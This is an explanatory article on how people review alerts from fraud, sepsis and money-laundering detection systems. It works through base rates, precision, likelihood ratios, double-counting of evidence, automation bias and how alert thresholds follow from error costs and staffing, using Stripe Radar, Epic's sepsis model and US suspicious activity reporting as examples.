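# Human review of AI alerts: what a decision-maker can know about error rates, uncertainty and thresholds

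## What does it mean for AI to assist a decision rather than make it?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Banks use such systems to pick out payments that may be fraudulent, hospitals to mark scans that may show cancer, and public agencies to select benefit claims for checking. Many of these systems contain a classifier, a statistical model that has learned from past cases with known outcomes and gives each new case a numerical score. If the score reaches a threshold that somebody set in advance, the system raises a flag, or alert, and a human reviewer examines the case. A flag signals that a case deserves a person's attention and is not a finding about the case.

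An automated decision-making system acts on its own output with no person in between, unlike a system that assists a person's decision. The difference is clear in principle, but one organisation often uses both kinds of system on the same stream of cases. Card payments are a good example.

### One card payment

When a customer orders from an online shop that uses the payment company Stripe, a system called Radar checks the payment for fraud. *How we built it*, an article by a Stripe engineer, puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds, far too fast for a person to take part.

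Radar gives each payment a score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, it blocks payments that score 75 or above by default. A score from 65 to 74 counts as elevated risk. The payment goes through, but shops on some plans can have it sent to a queue for review. Payments with lower scores go through as normal. Suppose the order scores 68, like a sample payment in Stripe's documentation, and is sent to the queue. The card has been charged, and the payment is waiting for someone at the shop to review it.

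According to Stripe's *Review payments*, an employee who opens a flagged payment sees the amount, the customer and card details, the risk level, a few of the factors that most affected the score, and other payments from the same card or IP address. The employee can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report it as fraud. A refund is permanent. A fraud report also adds the card and the customer's email address to the shop's block lists, so a genuine customer who is wrongly reported may have later orders blocked too.

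Three parties shape the outcome. Stripe, the developer, built the model and chose the default thresholds. The shop, as the deploying organisation, can write its own rules about which payments go to review, and decides how many people work through the queue and how long they get. The employee decides only the case on the screen. If the employee approves a fraudulent order, the shop generally pays, since Stripe tells businesses that they are "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept. If the employee refunds a genuine order, the shop loses a sale and the customer goes without the goods.

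The cardholder's bank or card company meanwhile runs checks of its own. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card.
2. Fixed if-then rules block the most obvious frauds before authorisation.
3. Expert-written scoring rules give each authorised payment a score.
4. A trained model scores it as well.
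5. Investigators examine the alerts, phone cardholders and label each payment "genuine" or "fraudulent".

Only the last layer needs people, and it works after the event. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that the wait for an investigator ranges from a few minutes to several days. The investigator can still block the card to prevent further fraud. The labels from these reviews then go back into the system as feedback and influence later scores.

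A missed fraud can cost the shop, the bank or the victim, depending on how the money moved. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body, records 3.78 million cases of card fraud in 2025 and £594.9 million in losses, or about 5.7p for every £100 spent. Banks refund almost all of these cases, so cardholders are mostly just inconvenienced. But the European Banking Authority, in a statement with the European Central Bank (2025), estimated that users bore about 85% of the 2024 fraud losses on bank transfers in the European Economic Area, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying.

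Reviewers can easily overlook that a flag may not come from the model. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes systems in which rules accept, decline or alert on a payment according to its risk score, its other features, or both. A rule might send every payment above a certain amount to review. PayPal displays the filters that flagged a transaction next to its risk score. Without that information, a reviewer may think the model rated this customer's payment as risky when the flag came from a shop's blanket rule.

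### Forms of assistance

Systems differ a good deal in how much of their working reaches the reviewer.

| Form | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | The case met some criterion for attention | Which criterion, and by how wide a margin |
| Visible score | How the case compares with others on the system's scale | How often cases with that score turn out to be true |
| Ranked queue | Which case to open first | Whether even the top case is likely to be true, and what never entered the queue |
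| Second reading of a scan | A finding or location to compare with the clinician's own reading | What the clinician would have concluded without it |
| Written assessment by a language model | Evidence and an argument in ordinary sentences | Evidence the model left out, and other ways to read what it kept |

A score that looks like a probability may not be one. The Fraud Detection Handbook gives the example of a rule that assigns 0.95 to a payment made on a different continent less than an hour after the previous one. An investigator chose that number, whereas the trained model in the next layer estimates a probability from data. A score of 0.95 from either would look the same on a screen.

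The change of role is sharper in medicine. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing software output, such as a lung cancer flag on a radiograph, a sepsis warning or a draft message to a patient. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the software's result can compare that result with an independent opinion. That independence is lost, or at least reduced, if the radiologist sees the result first.

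Written assessments are the newest form and probably the hardest to check. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that uses several language-model agents to investigate card alerts. One agent plans what to investigate, such as whether the cardholder often shops far from home. Another writes and runs code to retrieve and chart the relevant transactions, and a third interprets the charts. The cycle repeats until the planning agent judges that further inquiry is unlikely to change its assessment. The system then drafts a full account of every step and gives the analyst a shorter version with the evidence it considers most important.

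When a language model classified transactions from these reports alone, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity, both defined below) of 98–99% on two test datasets, so the reports contained enough information for the model to sort those cases. The result does not show whether a human analyst, given a fluent report with the wrong conclusion, would notice what it had left out.

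### The two-by-two table

A case may or may not be flagged, and it may or may not have the condition being checked for, so there are four possibilities. The numbers here are invented, with fraud set at ten times Stripe's estimated rate to keep them small.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The basic measures all come from this table:

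- The base rate is the share of all cases that truly have the condition: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Sensitivity, which engineers usually call recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- A missed case, or false negative, is a true case that the system did not flag. There are 2.
- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that the system flags: 32 of 990, or about 3%.
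- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true ones: 8 of 40, or 20%. Doctors call it positive predictive value.

People regularly confuse the last two measures. The system wrongly flags only 3% of genuine payments, but 80% of its flags are wrong. Both percentages come from the same 32 wrongly flagged payments, divided by all genuine payments in the first case and by all flags in the second. The gap between them depends heavily on the base rate of fraud. Stripe reports that Radar incorrectly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. This is a false positive rate, so a shop owner cannot tell from it what share of the blocked customers were honest.

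Overall accuracy, the share of cases sorted correctly, is misleading here. This system's accuracy is 96.6%, but a system that never flagged anything would score 99%.

### Four kinds of limit

"The system isn't perfect" can mean at least four things, and a reviewer would need to respond to each of them differently.

A person reviewing AI alerts may know how often the system is wrong, but that rate describes many cases together. If the system's precision is 20%, a shop employee can expect about eight frauds in a queue of forty alerts, but the figure doesn't help identify which ones.

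The output can also be uncertain for a particular case. Scores of 66 and 74 produce the same flag under Stripe's defaults, though the system rates the payment scored 74 as riskier. The model may also have little information about a first-time customer, and a single score may not show that.

The threshold is a different sort of limit because somebody chose it. If the shop sent payments to review at scores of 70 and above instead of 65, the employee would never see the order that scored 68, although nothing about the order or the model would have changed. Moving the threshold also changes the error rates, so an error rate is incomplete without its threshold. Stripe has published rough figures for three settings of a fraud tool it offers to card issuers, on a page it now marks as deprecated. When tuned to prevent fraud, the tool had a precision of 10–15% and caught 25–30% of fraud. Tuning it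 to approve more payments raised its precision to 25–30% but reduced the share of fraud it caught to 10–15%.

Finally, the system may measure something other than what the decision is about. With its refund recommendations, Stripe gives the chance of a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning, from 15% at the lowest confidence level to 72% at the highest. That is close to the chance of fraud but not the same, because a cardholder may dispute a purchase they forgot making, and a victim who never reads the statement won't dispute anything. Stripe's measure is arguably the right one for a shop deciding whether a refund now will prevent a dispute later, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether to accuse the customer of a crime, however accurately the model predicts disputes.

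### How advice settles outcomes

A system that formally only advises can still determine what happens, most often by sorting which cases reach a reviewer. In the table above, 960 payments go through without review. At the other end of Stripe's scale, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more, also without review. Reviewers judge only the payments in between, and they usually had no say in where that range begins and ends.

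An alert may also expire before anyone reviews it. Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, allows a bank to hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) explains that if no analyst has resolved the alert by then, the transfer settles by default and cannot be reversed. In the paper's simulation of Pix, 52% of alerts expired unresolved under one fixed rule. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to follow the daily pattern of arrivals cut that to 2%. Wherever the default is to let a case through, having too few staff when alerts arrive amounts to a decision to let it through.

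A reviewer may also examine a case and still decide as the system indicated. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes the case of SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. Bank employees formally decided on each loan, but they followed the score so consistently that in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as the automated decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed its rating when choosing between a charge and a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements.

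Frequent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because reviewers who thought hard about every case would also agree most of the time with a system that was usually right. The cases in which the system is wrong are more informative, but a high overall rate of agreement does not show how reviewers handle them.

There are still good reasons to expect reviewers to defer to the system. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over contrary evidence. Other reasons come from the job itself. Barot points to short deliberation times, and to the personal consequences of departing from a recommendation when an organisation would otherwise attribute the decision to the algorithm. The EDPS adds the fear that the system will later prove to have been right. An employee who approves a flagged order has visibly ignored a warning if the order turns out to be fraudulent,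 but may never learn of the mistake after refunding an honest customer.

How much a reviewer can add to a decision depends largely on whether they can learn something the model did not have. A bank investigator can phone the cardholder, whose answer may settle the matter whatever the score was. A shop employee may know that this customer always orders late at night, or that the delivery address is a freight depot. A reviewer with a long queue, no time to call anyone and only the risk factors the system selected can do little more than recheck the model's evidence.

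## How likely is a flagged case to be a real one?

A flag is some evidence about a case even before a reviewer investigates. How likely the flagged case is to be real depends on the base rate, the system's sensitivity and its false positive rate. The base rate is a property of the incoming cases rather than the software, which is probably why people so often leave it out.

### Ten thousand claims

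Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. It screens them with a system that has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. (All these numbers are invented.) The system flags 80 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. The reviewers therefore receive 575 flags, of which 80 are correct. Precision is 13.9%, or about one flag in seven.

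As a formula, with every rate written as a fraction:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The part before the division sign gives the true flags, and the part after it gives all flags. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* applies the same formula to mammograms. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%, a woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having cancer.

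Precision is low in the benefits office because genuine claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a system that caught every fraud would still have a precision of only 16.8%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise precision to 24.4%.

Suppose a second office buys the same system, but only 0.1% of its claims are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, the system flags 8 of the 10 frauds and about 500 genuine claims. Precision falls to about 1.6%, and reviewers open more than 60 files for each fraud they find, although the software works as well as before. The vendor might have tested the system on a set of claims that was half fraudulent and half genuine, which is convenient when fraud is rare. Precision on that set would be 94%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that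 figure, but it would be no use to either office.

### The same sum in odds

The calculation is quicker with odds. In the first office there is 1 fraudulent claim for every 99 genuine ones, so the odds of fraud before any flag are 1 to 99. The system flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of genuine ones, so a fraudulent claim is 16 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by it gives 16 to 99, or 16 chances in 115, which is again 13.9%. In the second office the odds are 1 to 999 before a flag and 16 to 999 after it, which is a probability of 1.6%.

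| Base rate | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 16 to 999 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 16 to 99 | 13.9% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 16 to 19 | 45.7% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Using odds separates the effect of the system, a multiplier of 16, from the local base rate of fraud. A multiplier of 16 is respectable, but a flagged claim is more likely fraudulent than not only where the base rate is above about 6%. The 16 is an average over flags with high and low scores.

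The absence of a flag is also evidence. It multiplies the odds of fraud by about 0.2, so the chance that an unflagged claim at the first office is fraudulent drops from 1% to about 0.2%.

### Counting a fact twice

Suppose the reviewer opens a flagged claim and sees that the claimant changed bank details last week. If 80% of fraudulent claims and 20% of genuine ones show such a change, then taken alone it multiplies the odds of fraud by four. The reviewer multiplies the flag's odds of 16 to 99 by four and gets 64 to 99, or a 39% chance of fraud.

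That is right if the model never saw the bank details and the change is unrelated to what it did see. But if the model used those details, most flagged claims will show a recent change, including the genuine ones. Perhaps 72 of the 80 flagged frauds show one, as do 360 of the 495 genuine claims flagged by mistake. The chance that a flagged claim with a recent change is fraudulent is then 72 in 432, or 16.7%. The correct multiplier is the share of flagged frauds with a recent change divided by the share of flagged genuine claims with one. Here it is about 1.2 instead of four.

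Review screens make this mistake easy. Stripe, for example, shows risk factors with a score. An employee can read those factors as further reasons to agree with the flag, even though the same factors produced it.

Professionals seem to double-count evidence they share with an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's probabilities on the screen. The AI used only the X-ray, so its evidence overlapped heavily with what the radiologists could see. It was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

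To find out why, the researchers modeled how each radiologist's odds changed when the AI's prediction appeared. The best-fitting model suggested that radiologists gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though the two overlap. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that ignoring this overlap can lead someone to a worse decision than they would have made alone, whereas someone who only underweights the AI still does better with it than without it.

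### What doctors answer

In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease, if one person in 1,000 has it and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. This is almost the same problem as the second benefits office's. The question did not give the test's sensitivity, but if the test catches every case the answer is about 2%, and 11 of the 60 got it right.

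Manrai and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2014 with 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, and 14 answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Greenspun, 2015) reports, quoting the study, that the most common answer was 95%, which 27 people gave. They presumably subtracted the 5% false positive rate from 100%, which gives the share of healthy people whom the test clears rather than the share of positive results that are correct. Some may have confused the false positive rate with the share of positive results that are wrong, and a reviewer who did the same with an alert system would be just as overconfident.

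People can get the precision wrong even when they are told the sensitivity. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes earlier experiments that gave clinicians all the figures they needed, as probabilities. Only about 10% worked out the precision correctly, and many gave the sensitivity instead.

The chance that a flagged case is real is easier to work out from whole numbers than from probabilities. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage rewrote such problems using counts, which they called natural frequencies. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* reproduces their mammogram example, in which 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Of those 100, 80 test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. The reader only has to divide 80 by the 1,030 positive tests to find that 7.8% of the women who test positive have cancer. The counts already include the base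 rate, so the reader doesn't have to remember to apply it. According to the review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, 48% of participants answered correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 22% with probabilities.

The effect has held up outside medicine. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 38.8% of managers' answers were correct with natural frequencies and 19.7% with percentages. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) starts from a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs that found lower success rates, with 24% correct for natural frequencies and 4% for probabilities. The format makes a large difference, but about three-quarters of people still fail. Weber and colleagues found that many of their participants converted the counts back into probabilities, presumably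 because school had taught them to, and then could not work out the answer.

The conditions were also easy, because every participant had the numbers on the page, which few reviewers of real alerts have. An organisation that can calculate the precision of its alerts would do better to do so once and give its reviewers the result in plain terms, such as "about one flag in seven is right".

### Sepsis alerts

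Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient record systems to a large share of American hospitals, sells a model that scores each adult patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set, staff get an alert.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model alerted on 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, and sepsis followed in 843 of them. Its sensitivity was 33% and its precision 12%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that staff would have had to check eight patients to find one true case, even if they responded only to each patient's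 first alert. The false positive rate was about 17%, so an alert only roughly doubled the odds of sepsis.

Epic had reported a much better AUROC, 76–83%, than the 63% the Michigan team found. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so a coin toss would score 50%. A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies and got 65%. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the difference came from how Epic had defined sepsis, not from a miscalculation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

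A doctor's own suspicion can also be double-counted. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up on 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included every score from the hospital stay, 62% when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If a doctor orders a culture, sees an alert an hour later and feels more confident, the alert may just reflect the suspicion that led to the order.

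The COVID-19 pandemic changed the patients while the model and the threshold stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may well have been right. The study did not measure accuracy, and a nurse on the ward could not have told whether precision had gone up or down.

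Those figures no longer apply to hospitals that have moved to the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which a hospital can tune on its own records. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The largest test of the second version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 visits to four health systems. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases. The multipliers below are calculated from the study's rounded rates.

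| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False positive rate | An alert multiplies the odds by about | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 15 | 20% |

At the same sensitivity, the second version had higher precision than the first at every site, where the first version's precision was 7–14%. But the table also shows that one hospital's figures are a poor guide to another's. An alert at MetroHealth was about three times as strong evidence of sepsis as one in Oregon, but was still less likely to be right because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory.

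Two features of the study probably make the model look more accurate than it is. The study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, since the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Staff could also see the alerts, and an alert may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define a case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which reduces the second concern.

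Precision also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Counting each stay once, precision was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to deal with each alert. When the researchers checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often mute the alert for a while after it fires. In this test, muting it for eight hours cut the AUROC from 62% to 53%, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

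In the same study, the model wrongly flagged about 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, so an alert only doubled the odds of sepsis in that age group. For patients under 34, it wrongly flagged under 1% of those without sepsis, and an alert multiplied the odds by more than 40, though this multiplier is rough because the group had only 54 cases. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, yet an alert there was less likely to be right (13.7% against 22.9%). A doctor could not learn this from a hospital-wide precision or multiplier. Benefit systems can have similar gaps between age groups.

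What counts as a real case depends partly on the definition chosen. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a locally trained second version of the model on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system and checked it against three standard definitions of sepsis. Between 1.2% and 2.9% of visits counted as cases, depending on the definition. With thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alerts, precision was 11.4% under the definition used to train the model and 6.8% and 5.9% under the other two. Precision did not pass 50% at any threshold.

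Other models may be somewhat better. Wong and colleagues note that higher AUROCs have been reported for research systems such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch than for Epic's second version. But AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a model with an AUROC of 90% can still be wrong in most of its alerts. Wong and colleagues consider a heavy alert load a limitation of every sepsis model.

An alert with low precision can still be useful. If a check takes a nurse a few minutes and a missed case can kill, seven false alarms for each true case may be acceptable, at least until they wear down the staff's attention. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system, though the studies covered many kinds of system. For Epic's model in particular, Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting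 that it saves lives, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They doubt the size of that effect, because staff who look harder for sepsis also record milder cases, which are less likely to be fatal.

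## Who sets the alert threshold, and what does crossing it mean?

The vendor or the organisation that bought the system, rather than the reviewer, usually sets the alert threshold. Lowering it results in fewer missed cases but more false alerts, and only a better model can reduce both.

The table compares the original alert threshold in the benefits office example with a stricter and a looser one on the same model. The office has 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent. All the numbers are again invented.

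| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed | Genuine claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 5% |

As the threshold falls, each extra fraud found comes with more false flags. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 30 more frauds and adds 396 false flags, or about 13 per extra fraud. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds another 15 frauds and adds 1,485 false flags, or 99 per extra fraud. Whether 99 is too many depends on how bad a false flag is compared with a missed fraud, which can't be determined from the model.

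### The cost rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose a claim has probability p of being fraudulent. If the system flags the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the claim is genuine. If the system lets the claim pass, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

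which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. A claim just above that threshold is about 95% likely to be innocent, but flagging it is still correct, because a flag means that the claim is worth checking, not that it is probably guilty.

If a miss is as bad as 20 false flags, the middle setting is the best of the three. Its errors are equivalent to 895 false flags, compared with 1,099 for the strict setting and 2,080 for the loose one. The strict setting is best only if a miss is less bad than about 13 false flags, and the loose one only if a miss is worse than 99.

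The rule works only if the score is a true probability, which the next section discusses. The threshold it gives also depends on whose losses the office counts. An office that counts ten minutes of an investigator's time, but not the weeks a claimant waits for money, will choose a lower threshold than one that counts both.

Each later step needs its own threshold, because the harm done by a mistake differs from step to step. Stopping a genuine claimant's payments might be as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, which would put the threshold for stopping payments at 50%. If prosecuting an innocent person is nine times as bad as failing to prosecute a guilty one, the threshold for prosecution is 90%. A claim whose probability of fraud is just above 4.8% is far below both thresholds.

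### When the system only advises

If the benefits system acted alone, every false flag would stop someone's payments. When a reviewer checks each flag first, a false one mostly just takes up the reviewer's time, so the threshold can be lower. A reviewer can also close a false flag but never sees fraud that the system didn't flag, which is another reason to set a low threshold.

The limit is the reviewer's attention. Suppose the office has 40 hours to review these claims, and reviewers recognise fewer frauds when they hurry. The recognition rates below are invented.

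| Threshold | Flags | Minutes per flag | Flagged frauds recognised | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 149 | 16 | 90% | 45 |
| Middle | 575 | 4 | 75% | 60 |
| Loose | 2,075 | 1.2 | 40% | 38 |

If a miss cost 200 times as much as a false flag, the loose setting would be the best of the three for a system acting alone, but that setting catches the fewest frauds with these reviewers.

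Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for cockpits, power plants and automated factories. They modelled the machine and the operator as two detectors with noisy, partly overlapping information, where the machine's alert prompts the operator to look. Designers usually pick the threshold that gives the machine alone the best detection and false alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the machine and operator together, and that taking the operator's workload into account could bring large gains. Their result is mathematical, so it does not show how far a particular office should move its threshold.

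False flags take time to review, and a reviewer who has just closed nineteen of them may not give the twentieth flag a fair reading. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a later study of people working with an automated aid, starts from the observation that users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help.

### What a yes or no leaves out

At the middle threshold, about one in seven of the 575 flagged claims is fraudulent. The rate is a third among the 149 that would also have been flagged at the strict threshold, but only 7% among the other 426. A reviewer who sees only a flag has no reason to treat the two groups differently. A claim just below the threshold gets no attention at all, although it is nearly identical to one just above.

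Part of the trouble is that signal detection theory, the standard theory of alarms, sorts every state of the world into signal or noise, and usually every response into yes or no. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point this out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, and their fuzzy version lets an event be a signal to some degree. That suits work in which the truth comes in degrees, such as deciding whether a bank transfer is "suspicious".

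A system can keep more information by offering more than two answers. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each money-laundering alert, with a confidence estimate and supporting evidence. The assistant was tested only on synthetic data, so its value to a working analyst is unknown.

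### Thresholds set by staff numbers

Many organisations set the threshold by how many cases their staff can review. If that is 200 a day, the system sends the 200 cases with the highest scores, and the threshold is the score of the 200th. This uses the available hours and protects the time for each review. But the threshold then changes with the volume of work, so a flag means that a claim ranked high that day. A claim with a 12% chance of being fraudulent might be reviewed on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Monday.

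The cost threshold is still worth working out. If costs justify checking everything above 5% but staff can only check cases above 30%, the cases in between go unchecked only for lack of staff. A manager who knows roughly how many there are can argue for more staff, or at least knows what the current staff leave unchecked.

### From money-laundering alert to report

Money laundering usually means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legal. American banks must watch for it and file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a bank must generally file one if it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

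FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) sets out the usual path to a report:

1. The bank runs a monitoring system, which may be anything from a manual process to a fully automated one.
2. When the system raises an alert, staff decide whether it points to a real risk or is a false positive.
3. If the risk looks real, they gather more information and open a case.
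4. A reviewer with the authority to decide judges whether the bank must report the activity.
5. If not, the bank records why.
6. If so, staff write the report and file it.

Much of this monitoring still relies on fixed rules. *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), citing a 2024 study, describes the replacement of rules with machine learning as more an aspiration than a reality. A common rule looks for "structuring", which means splitting cash into deposits just below $10,000 to avoid a report that banks must file above that amount. A market trader who deposits $9,600 every Friday could trigger the same rule.

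Most alerts go no further than the bank. The best-known figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. FinCEN's notice adds that they filed SARs on an average of 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases. Together these figures suggest that about one alert in ten became a case. This estimate is rough because, as FinCEN notes, the banks counted only money-laundering alerts but included fraud reports among their SARs, and because several alerts can lead to a single report.

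FinCEN applied the 42% to the whole country and estimated that institutions had reviewed 5.6 million cases in 2019 and closed 3.2 million of them without filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). The Bank Policy Institute told FinCEN in 2024 that a completed SAR took 21.41 hours on average, ten times the agency's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*.

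Even a filed suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't prove a crime, and the Bank Policy Institute describes SARs as "not reflections of guilt". A bank can see that the payments don't fit the customer's stated business, but it usually can't see where the money came from. Among the surveyed banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement.

The other 96% may still have been useful or right, since investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. In the same year, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the US tax authority began with a bank's report of some kind, usually a SAR. Courts convicted 2,795 FBI suspects "tied to" SARs or cash reports, though an agent may have found the report only after the investigation had begun. None of these figures measures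 the precision of SARs, because nobody establishes whether most of them were right.

Judge and Kashyap (2024) warn that the American system can affect people's access to financial services and intrude on civil liberties, often in ways that are not apparent. One bank's false report concerned Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

### Are 90 to 95% of alerts false?

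People in the industry often repeat that 90 to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, attributes the figure to a report by the accounting firm PwC but doesn't give the report's title or date. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, call rates above 90–95% "frequently reported" but have no data of their own on them. Both sources call the figure a false positive rate, but it is the share of alerts that are false. Irwin (2026), an executive at a vendor, used the 95% figure in the headline of an opinion piece, *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator’s problem*.

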